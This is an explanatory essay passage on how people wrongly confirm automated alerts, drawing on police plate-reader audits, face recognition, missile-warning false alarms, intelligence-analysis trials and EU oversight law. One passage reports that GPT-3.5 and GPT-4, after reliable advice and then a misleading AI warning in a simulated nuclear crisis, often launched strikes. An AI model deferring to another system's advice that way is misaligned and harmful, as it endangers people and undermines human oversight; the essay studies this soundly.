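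A face-recognition match is especially easy to confirm by mistake. Suppose police compare a photograph of a fraudster with ten million others, and the software has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching any innocent person. It will match about ten innocent people. If it also finds the fraudster, each of the 11 matches has a 9% chance of being the right one, if nothing else distinguishes them.

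A detective who compares a match with the original photograph will see two similar faces, because the software selected the match for its similarity. The comparison is still useful because the detective may spot a difference that the software missed, but the resemblance itself should hardly raise the 9%. A bank record, a phone's location or a witness who saw the suspect somewhere else could change it a lot.

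### Stolen-car alerts in Los Angeles

Single cases can't show how often people catch false alerts. Two California police departments have published counts, though neither set out to study bias.

*Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field*, a July 2026 report by the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, covers the Los Angeles Police Department's use of number-plate readers in August and September 2025. Officers recovered 337 stolen vehicles after alerts in those two months. In another 161 cases, they confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but further investigation found that the vehicle was not stolen.

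The two figures add up to 161 wrong alerts, which is 32% of the 498 alerts that officers pursued and 2.7% of the 5,911 different plates that the alerts concerned. Neither percentage is a reliable error rate for all alerts, because the first leaves out the alerts that officers did not pursue and the second is accurate only if all of those were right.

The department's records are not enough to calculate the true figure. For 4,575 alerts, officers confirmed the plate and selected either "no action taken" or nothing, which the software recorded the same way. Nobody knows how many of those vehicles were stolen. For another 1,182, several officers had typically responded to one incident, and the recorded action did not match what had happened. These two groups, the 161 and the 337 add up to 6,255, which is more than the number of plates, so the inspector general's categories must overlap or count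 different things.

The records also come from only one of the department's camera systems. About 1,500 police cars have an interior camera made by Axon, and officers can record in Axon's software what they did about an alert. They can't do this for alerts from another company's roof cameras, which are on about 140 cars.

Press reports went further than the audit. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* attributed the 161 alerts to Flock Safety, another of the department's suppliers, although the outcomes came from Axon's system. The title of 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* implies that officers stopped the drivers. Officers probably stopped some of them, but the inspector general does not say how many of the 161 vehicles they stopped.

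Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight* is closer to the audit because it describes a problem with inaccurate or outdated information. The cameras compare plates with "hot lists" of wanted vehicles. An entry stays on the California Department of Justice's list until the agency that added it removes it. If that agency recovers a car but is slow to remove the entry, the owner can be driving the car again while it is still listed.

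An officer who carefully compares the plate with the alert will not discover this mistake, because the two will match, and the match will make the alert seem more certain. A police car with two cameras can make matters worse, because both may send an alert about the same plate at the same moment. Agreement between the cameras makes a misread plate less likely, but it offers no protection against an outdated list.

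The alert does not immediately show why a plate is on the list, so officers have to look up the reason on the car's computer. Department policy requires them to try to verify an alert before they stop anyone. The inspector general found that officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests. In such a stop, officers typically call for reinforcements, draw their weapons and order people out of the vehicle. The audit gives no equivalent figure for the 161 vehicles that were not stolen, where it would be most useful for assessing the harm done by false alerts.

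### Stolen-car alerts in Roseville

Police in Roseville, a city near Sacramento, examined 1,427 alerts from their Flock cameras about stolen vehicles or felonies and found that the cameras had misread the plate in 1,011 of them, or 71%. The alerts date from 2023 and 2024, according to Davis Vanguard, a local news site. One man's car set off at least six alerts because the software kept reading a 9 on his plate as an 8.

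The 71% is a share of alerts, not of all the plates the cameras read, so a fairly good detector can produce it when real cases are rare, as in the earlier screening example. Suppose a million cars pass, and the camera correctly spots 100 wanted cars. It misreads 5% of all plates, or 50,000, and one misreading in 200 happens to match a plate on the list. That makes 250 false alerts and 100 correct ones, so 71% of the alerts are misreads even though the camera reads 95% of plates correctly.

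Flock replied that its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly under optimal conditions. It added that Roseville's equipment was older, was mounted higher and farther from the cars than the company recommends, and photographed only the backs of vehicles. But a camera that read exactly 96% of characters correctly would get every character right on a seven-character plate only about 75% of the time (0.96⁷), if its mistakes were independent.

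Roseville's police say that none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. Their procedure makes this believable. A dispatcher first checks for a misread by comparing the photograph with the plate on the list. The dispatcher then asks the agency that listed the car whether the car is still wanted, which can expose an outdated entry of the kind that caused trouble in Los Angeles. Officers who find the car have to read the plate themselves and confirm it with the dispatcher.

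However, this claim comes from the department. Davis Vanguard reports more cautiously that the police were not aware of any wrongful stops. The records might omit drivers who were stopped briefly and let go. Even if the records are complete, zero in 1,011 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 340.

The officers' experience with the cameras may also have helped. A police supervisor said that 16 of 17 plates flagged in one week of April 2025 were wrong. Officers who see results like that would be suspicious even without a rule. In the chemical plant experiments, students checked nearly every alarm when most were false but often accepted alarms without checking when most were true. If police behave similarly, a department with more accurate cameras might do worse at catching the errors that remain.

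Suspicion and slow procedures can also let thieves escape. The department counts 416 correct matches but does not report how many of those vehicles it found, so nobody can tell how many cars it missed because of the checks.

The two departments' figures can't be compared directly because they cover different mistakes. Roseville's 1,011 are plates that the cameras misread, and some of its 416 correct matches may have been for cars no longer wanted. Los Angeles's 161 are plates that the cameras read correctly, and the inspector general gives no count of misreads. At most 29% of Roseville's alerts concerned a wanted car, but nobody has published enough data to set a useful limit for Los Angeles.

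### Sorting the cases by cause

| Case | Information that could expose the mistake | What people did with it |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Data from the sensor sites | Officers obtained it and rejected the alarm |
| Petrov, 1983 | Ground radar, some minutes later | Petrov rejected the alert before he could have it |
| Vincennes, 1988 | The climb and the civilian transponder code | The crew misread or discounted it |
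| Patriot, 2003 | Not clear | Operators probably accepted the identification without an effective check |
| Kenwood High School, 2025 | The safety staff's cancellation | The principal did not see it in time |
| Angela Lipps, 2025 | Where she was at the time of the frauds | Unknown |
| Los Angeles, 161 alerts | The car's current status | The hot list did not yet include it |
| Roseville, 1,011 alerts | The photograph and the plate itself | Staff checked it and, as far as the police know, stopped nobody |

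The Vincennes is the only case that closely resembles people discounting evidence, and there the label came from the crew's own expectations. The Patriot case is the most likely example of a skipped check. None of the cases clearly shows someone searching one-sidedly for evidence that an alert was right. The Lipps investigation may be an example, but the published account is inconclusive. Public accounts rarely list what people looked up, so one-sided searches could be common but go unreported.

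In Baltimore County, the safety staff cancelled the alert, but the principal overlooked the message until it was too late. In Los Angeles, the correction had apparently not reached the hot list, so officers couldn't see it there. In the Berlin experiments, by contrast, participants could always open the reading that would show the diagnosis was wrong. An officer who follows an outdated hot list may have reasoned well from the information on the screen, and training that officer to resist confirmation bias would not update the list.

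Confirmation bias may still have contributed to the missed message in Baltimore County, because a principal who believes an alert may be less inclined to look for a message cancelling it. But an enlarged picture that fills a phone's screen would hide the message from a sceptic as well, and the inspector general's reported findings don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Better records would help distinguish some of these cases. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General recommended a standard way of documenting every stop that begins with an alert. If officers also recorded what they checked before the stop and when the hot list entry was last confirmed, an auditor could distinguish an officer who skipped the check from one who made it and received the wrong answer.

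## Which training, procedures and designs reduce the error

Many ways to stop people accepting false alerts make them more sceptical of every alert, which spares some innocent people but lets some real threats through. Suppose training makes the bank's analysts more sceptical, so that they confirm 200 fewer of the 999 false alerts but dismiss nine more of the 90 real ones. The training is worthwhile only if a missed theft does less than about 22 times as much harm as a false accusation. Researchers have rarely measured both the drop in confirmed false alerts and the rise in dismissed real ones.

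### Practice with a system that fails

Letting people see a machine fail is one way to stop them accepting its warnings too readily. An undergraduate tested this for a thesis by presenting 113 people with five imaginary nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 indicators, such as a sudden near-silence in North Korean communications. Participants had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of an attack and decide whether to launch nuclear weapons first. Some also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a military AI model.

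After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

| Experience in the first four crises | Launched a strike in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Reliable AI advice | 31.4% |
| AI advice that was badly wrong once | 9.1% |
| No AI advice (and none in the fifth) | 8.8% |

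A single earlier failure seems to have cancelled the effect of the misleading warning. The percentages are consistent with 11 launches in a group of 35 people, 4 in a group of 44 and 3 in a group of 34. With numbers this small, the failure could have reduced the launch rate by anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points. In the Berlin simulations, people also seemed to become more careful after an early failure.

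The AI greatly overstated the risk in both the staged failure and the later one, so participants may have learned to expect only that kind of mistake. The fifth crisis contained no real attack, so the result doesn't show whether the same people would have dismissed a correct warning. They had also seen the staged failure only minutes before, whereas an officer who practises in January may have had months of accurate alerts by December.

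About two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise, and a survey doesn't reproduce the fear of a real crisis. No group received the same advice from a human, so participants might have followed any confident adviser. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people rely less on an adviser after seeing it fail than that they trust machines in particular.

Telling people about system errors takes less effort than staging an error. In *Check the box!* (2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those the researchers had warned about system errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly. Participants who checked more also tended to choose better applicants, but this may be because careful people do both. Reminding participants that they were responsible for the decision did not increase checking.

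The researchers had expected the reminder to work, because responsibility for accuracy had reduced automation bias in an earlier flight simulation. In another simulation they cite, two-person crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone. Participants who learned about automation bias and were told to verify the system did better than those who were only told to verify it. Instructions to check a system may therefore work better if they explain why checking matters.

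### The eight steps of competing hypotheses

Heuer's table of hypotheses and evidence is the centre of a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. It targets analysts who settle on one explanation and collect support for it. An analyst who follows it has to:

1. List all the possible explanations, making sure that only one of them can be true.
2. List the relevant evidence, including anything that ought to be there but isn't.
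3. Draw a table and mark each item as consistent with each explanation, inconsistent with it or irrelevant to it.
4. Delete the items that don't help to separate the explanations, and reconsider the list of explanations.
5. Count the inconsistent items. The explanation with the fewest is provisionally the most likely.
6. Ask whether the conclusion would change if a few important items were wrong.
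7. Report how likely each explanation is and why the others seem worse.
8. List future events that would support the conclusion or count against it.

For the clerk's alert, the list of explanations is probably the most useful part of the procedure, because it could make the analyst think of a backup program before opening any records. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer particularly recommends the procedure for controversial questions, because the table leaves an audit trail. A supervisor could see from the table whether the analyst had considered a backup.

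Counting only the inconsistent items is harder to defend. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five items. Four strongly support one hypothesis and the fifth strongly contradicts it, so it scores −2. Another hypothesis has one weak item in its favour, one weak item against it and three irrelevant ones, so it scores −1 and ranks higher.

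Mandel and his co-authors suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. One odd record rarely refutes a claim about an individual clerk the way one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white.

### Trials of the method

Since 2004, American law has required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques such as ACH. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reports that the agencies have still made little effort to find out whether the techniques improve their analysis.

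*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a trial with 50 British intelligence analysts. The researchers randomly assigned half to receive a half-day of ACH training before the test and half to receive it afterwards. Each analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was, how common 12 characteristics were in each, and which of those characteristics the man had. Unlike the task in the Iowa study, this one had a right answer that the researchers could calculate.

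| | Trained in ACH | Not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well items separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The trained analysts handled the evidence more thoroughly but were no better at finding the right answer. Neither group did much better than random guessing, which would be right one time in four.

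The sizes of the tribes help to explain this. The right answer was the Conda, who made up 30% of the population and had a 46% chance of being the man's tribe given all the evidence. Someone who weighed all 12 items perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes would have chosen the Acanda, by 36% to 33%, although they made up only 5% of the population. ACH's eight steps don't include using base rates, which is a serious gap in a remedy for false alerts, because most alerts are false when real threats are rare.

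Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave, and found the untrained group slightly more accurate than the trained group. They cut the average error by 61% with a statistical correction that made each analyst's probabilities consistent with one another and then combined the answers of several analysts. A bank could use this correction only for alerts that several people had assessed, and it wouldn't remove an error they all shared, such as too much faith in the same alert.

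Defenders of ACH can reasonably object that the trial may have tested a short course more than the method, since only five of the 25 trained analysts counted just the inconsistent items, as the procedure requires. Dhami and colleagues say they were interested in how analysts use ACH in practice. They also doubt that ACH would do better on real problems, where the evidence is messier.

The task left out two things that matter for alerts. It gave the analysts all four hypotheses, so the trial could not show whether ACH helps people think of an innocent explanation. The analysts also weren't told at the start that the man was probably an Acanda, so they had no initial label that could bias them.

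The Iowa study did lead people towards particular explanations. ACH reduced confirmation bias among participants without intelligence experience but not among current and former analysts, who were less biased to begin with. Experienced analysts may already do informally what ACH prescribes. In the tribes trial, 16 of the 25 untrained analysts drew a table of hypotheses and evidence without being told to.

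Supporters can also cite a comparison published in 2000 by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, which found that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006). A review published in 2017 called the method effective and its evidence highly credible. Mandel and colleagues reject that conclusion because the studies were small and their results mixed. A more recent review of six experiments found that ACH as a whole had little or no benefit and might even harm judgment, though parts of it might help.

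Maegherman and colleagues (2020) tested the search for evidence more directly. They gave 191 law students a case against a suspect and let them choose questions to investigate. Some students had learned the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and the rest had only received information about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, and ACH made no difference. Every student had some preparation, so the study doesn't show how people search without any.

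ACH also takes time. Shea (2021), in *Breaking Past AI's Confirmation Bias*, writes that analysts often skip it for short tasks because it is cumbersome. If each table takes 20 minutes, the bank would need 363 hours to make one for each of its 1,089 alerts. The bank would do better to save the procedure for when it is about to accuse somebody.

### Assigned dissent

A devil's advocate is someone a group appoints to argue against the prevailing view. The role is meant to protect doubters from pressure to agree and to make the group consider alternatives. In *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making*, Lemay proposes using devil's advocates when organisations respond to cyber attacks. He combines this with repeated rounds of analysis of competing hypotheses, in which investigators look for evidence that would disprove a hypothesis.

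Everyone knows the devil's advocate has to object, so at the bank's meeting about the clerk, an objection from a colleague in that role would not reveal that four of the six people present had real doubts. The colleague might still mention the backup schedule, which would be useful whatever the motive.

According to a third-party summary of the RAND report, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that devil's advocacy doesn't necessarily make groups re-examine their assumptions and sometimes makes them more confident. The summary concludes that authentic dissent works better. Perhaps people feel they have dealt with the objections once somebody has recited them. A manager could easily find authentic dissent by asking everyone to write down a probability before anybody speaks. In the example, that would reveal all four doubters.

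Individuals can also challenge their own conclusions by imagining how they would have responded if the same evidence had pointed the other way. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which this reduced the tendency to discount conflicting evidence. An analyst who decides that a clever thief would have sent the files to the bank's own archive server could ask how they would have interpreted a transfer to an outside server. If that would also have looked like theft, the destination can't be evidence of theft.

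Longer training may have lasting effects. Morewedge and colleagues had people play a video game that measured their confirmation bias, explained it and gave them feedback on their answers. One session reduced the bias for at least two months, but lower scores on a test of bias don't guarantee better decisions about alerts.

### Looking at the evidence before the alert

Forensic examiners face a similar problem when a computer suggests a match. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the FBI's computer searched for matches to a fingerprint that Spanish police had found on a bag of detonators, and listed 20 candidates. FBI examiners wrongly matched the print to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. He spent two weeks in jail before Spanish police matched the print to another man.

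*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Justice Department, Office of the Inspector General, 2006) found that the examiners' reasoning was partly circular. After seeing Mayfield's clear fingerprint, they began to find its features in the blurred one from the bag. The FBI later required examiners to record what they saw in a crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's.

In the bank's case, the analyst would assess the clerk's records before learning why the software flagged the clerk. This is difficult because the alert is the only reason to open the records. The bank could hide the alert's label and risk score, but the analyst would then take longer to find the relevant files.

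It could also mix the 1,089 flagged accounts with an equal number of unflagged ones. At £5 a check, this would cost another £5,445. The extra checks would probably find none of the ten threats the software missed, since those are among 98,911 unflagged accounts.

Trials with AI advice suggest that judging first makes people resist advice, good or bad. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The West Point cadets, who also judged first, rarely changed their answers.

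Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people over-relied on an AI's advice less when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were shown the advice with an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so an office that lets its analysts choose how alerts are presented may well lose the benefit.

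People who judge the evidence before seeing an automated alert are less likely to accept a false alert, but they also reject some correct ones. This approach suits tasks that people can do fairly well by themselves, such as reading a number plate, better than it suits network security, where an analyst may see nothing wrong in records that a good detector has rightly flagged.

### A blind second reviewer

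In the Mayfield case, a second FBI examiner verified the match knowing that a colleague had already made it. A blind reviewer would not know the colleague's conclusion, or even that there was one.

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery et al., 2011) reports a test of 169 fingerprint examiners who worked independently. Five examiners declared a match between prints from different people. No other examiner who saw the same pairs made the same mistake, so a blind second review would have exposed all of these errors. Examiners also wrongly ruled out 7.5% of true matches, and independent review caught most of those errors.

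The number of true matches missed depends on how disagreements between examiners are handled. If the police act only when two examiners both declare a match, and each independently rules out 7.5% of true matches, the police will miss 14.4% of true matches. Sending disagreements to a third examiner would recover many of these but take longer.

Two analysts who have both read "possible data theft" are not fully independent, even if neither knows what the other decided. An AI reviewer that has read the alert is not fully independent either. The thesis experiment also put two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, through the nuclear crises. Without AI advice, neither model launched a strike in the fifth crisis in any of ten runs. After reliable advice followed by the misleading warning, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. A bank that wants a second opinion from a model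 should probably not show it the alert.

### Confirmation by a second kind of sensor

*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) describes how American missile warning uses two kinds of sensor, a principle known as dual phenomenology. Satellites detect a missile within seconds of launch and track it while its engines burn. Radars track it independently once it comes over the horizon, and NORAD compares the two sets of data in light of other intelligence.

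Checking an alert against a different type of sensor guards against mistakes that only one type makes. The sunlit clouds that fooled the Soviet satellites in 1983 would not have fooled a radar. The gain can be as large as with the bank's two AI models, whose agreement raised the chance of a real threat from 8.3% to 89%, assuming their mistakes were unrelated. But a system that alerts only when both detectors agree would miss 19 of the 100 threats, compared with ten for a single detector.

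The rule also takes time, because the officer has to wait for radar. According to Sankaran, a missile may take from eight to 35 minutes to reach its target. Waiting leaves time for a decision if the flight lasts 35 minutes, but may leave almost none if it lasts eight. An officer also has to know when the radar should be able to detect a missile, because an empty screen before then is not evidence that the satellite alert is wrong.

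A rule that requires more than one sensor to confirm an attack can fail completely when the fault is outside the sensors. In 1979, training data appeared on NORAD's screens, and it could have shown an attack confirmed by any number of sensors.

When both sensors agree, decision-makers may have little left to judge. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who thought the system reduced the decision-maker's role to endorsing the output of the sensors and communication systems. That is reasonable if the sensors are independent, but officers will be least prepared to question the system on the rare occasion when the sensors are not independent.

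### Graded alarms and displayed error rates

A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as amber for a possible threat and red for a probable one. It is meant to reduce the cry-wolf effect and the time wasted on weak alerts. Suppose the bank splits its 1,089 alerts as follows.

| | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |
| Amber | 30 | 899 | 3.2% |

A team with time to examine only 300 alerts would find about 25 threats by choosing alerts at random, and about 65 by examining all 160 red alerts and 140 of the amber ones. This would make better use of the team's time without making the detector more accurate. However, the team would miss about 25 of the 30 threats with amber alerts, and analysts might come to ignore amber alerts completely.

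*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded alarms with ordinary ones while participants did a second task. People trusted the graded alarms more, responded to them more often and did better at both tasks. When participants could check the raw data, they responded more accurately to both types of alarm, but checking hurt their performance on the second task only with the ordinary alarms.

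A red alert could strengthen an analyst's first impression of guilt, so its grade is more useful for deciding what to examine first than for judging what the records show.

Designers can also show how often the system is right. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends giving people confidence scores. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that these scores helped people adjust their trust in an AI's individual predictions but did not by themselves improve the final decisions. To make better decisions, people also need some way to improve on the predictions they doubt.

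For threat alerts, the most useful figure to show is the share of recent alerts of that type that proved real. "Three of the last 100 alerts like this were thefts" is harder to misread than "99% accurate". But if investigators wrongly confirm false alerts, those mistakes will inflate the figure.

### Explanations and tools that argue the other side

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations from an AI made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong. The participants were using the AI's advice to judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions.

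A typical explanation lists the reasons for an alert and leaves out the reasons to doubt it. If the software explains that the clerk copied several hundred files at night, the analyst can verify that and feel reassured that the alert is correct, much as the principal in Baltimore County enlarged the image that had set off the alert. The explanation would help more if the software had made an obvious error, such as reading the wrong account. Showing more of the underlying data may also help. *Check the box!* recommends less condensed data after comparing two versions of its dashboard.

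Better displays can direct attention to contrary evidence. Dhami and colleagues cite a study by Cook and Smallman in which naval personnel focused less on confirming items when they saw the evidence in graphical displays.

Most search and recommendation software finds more documents like those the analyst has already chosen. Shea proposes software that would also suggest related search terms, group the results by topic and look for evidence on every branch of an argument, including the branches that would disprove it. In the clerk's case, such a tool might look up the backup schedule without the analyst having to think of it. Nobody has shown that this improves decisions, and a wider search gives the analyst more documents to read.

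Sankaran proposes training an algorithm on past false alarms so that, during a nuclear alert, it could generate arguments that no attack is under way. But few false alarms are well documented, and the algorithm would also need testing on real attacks, of which there are none.

A tool that offers innocent explanations for alerts could be dangerous if it were too persuasive. If it produced a convincing explanation for 95% of false alarms and 90% of real attacks, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.95 (0.90/0.95), so a convincing explanation should barely change an officer's mind. An officer who didn't know those two rates might dismiss a real attack.

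### Legal duties to check

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), interpret the output correctly and override it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule in policing and border control where it would be disproportionate.

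These duties do not yet apply, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it will not cover missile warning.

Warning people about system errors may help a little, since it increased checking in the hiring experiment. But the European Union's data protection supervisor doubts that simply adding a human will prevent wrongful decisions. One example in its report is an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the AI was wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

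The supervisor also describes a Polish programme that used software to sort job seekers into categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could override the software, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The right to override helps little if employees have no time to use it or expect trouble afterwards.

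Even a diligent check can fail if people may choose what to look at. Suppose the bank has to verify every alert, and each account has ten records like those in the earlier example, which fit theft 90% of the time for a thief and 30% of the time for an innocent owner. The bank could adopt any of these rules:

| Rule for confirming an alert | False alerts confirmed, out of 999 | Real threats confirmed, out of 90 |
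|---|---|---|
| Find any two records that fit theft | 850 | 90 |
| Open two records chosen in advance, and require both to fit | 90 | 73 |
| Open all ten records, and require at least seven to fit | 11 | 89 |

An analyst who can search until two records fit will confirm 85% of the false alerts. Two genuine records will support each confirmed case, so an auditor who sees only the file will think the checks worked. Choosing the records in advance prevents most of these false confirmations but misses 17 of the thieves who triggered an alert. Opening every record is far more accurate but requires reading 10,890 of them.

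Real records are less independent than this, so the last rule would probably do worse in practice. The bank could still require analysts to open the records most likely to clear a suspect and report what they find. Roseville's rule is similar, because it tells dispatchers and officers exactly what to compare and whom to ask. Article 14 does not list records that staff must check, so a company could give them the time, training and authority to overrule the software and still let them look only for evidence that the software was right.
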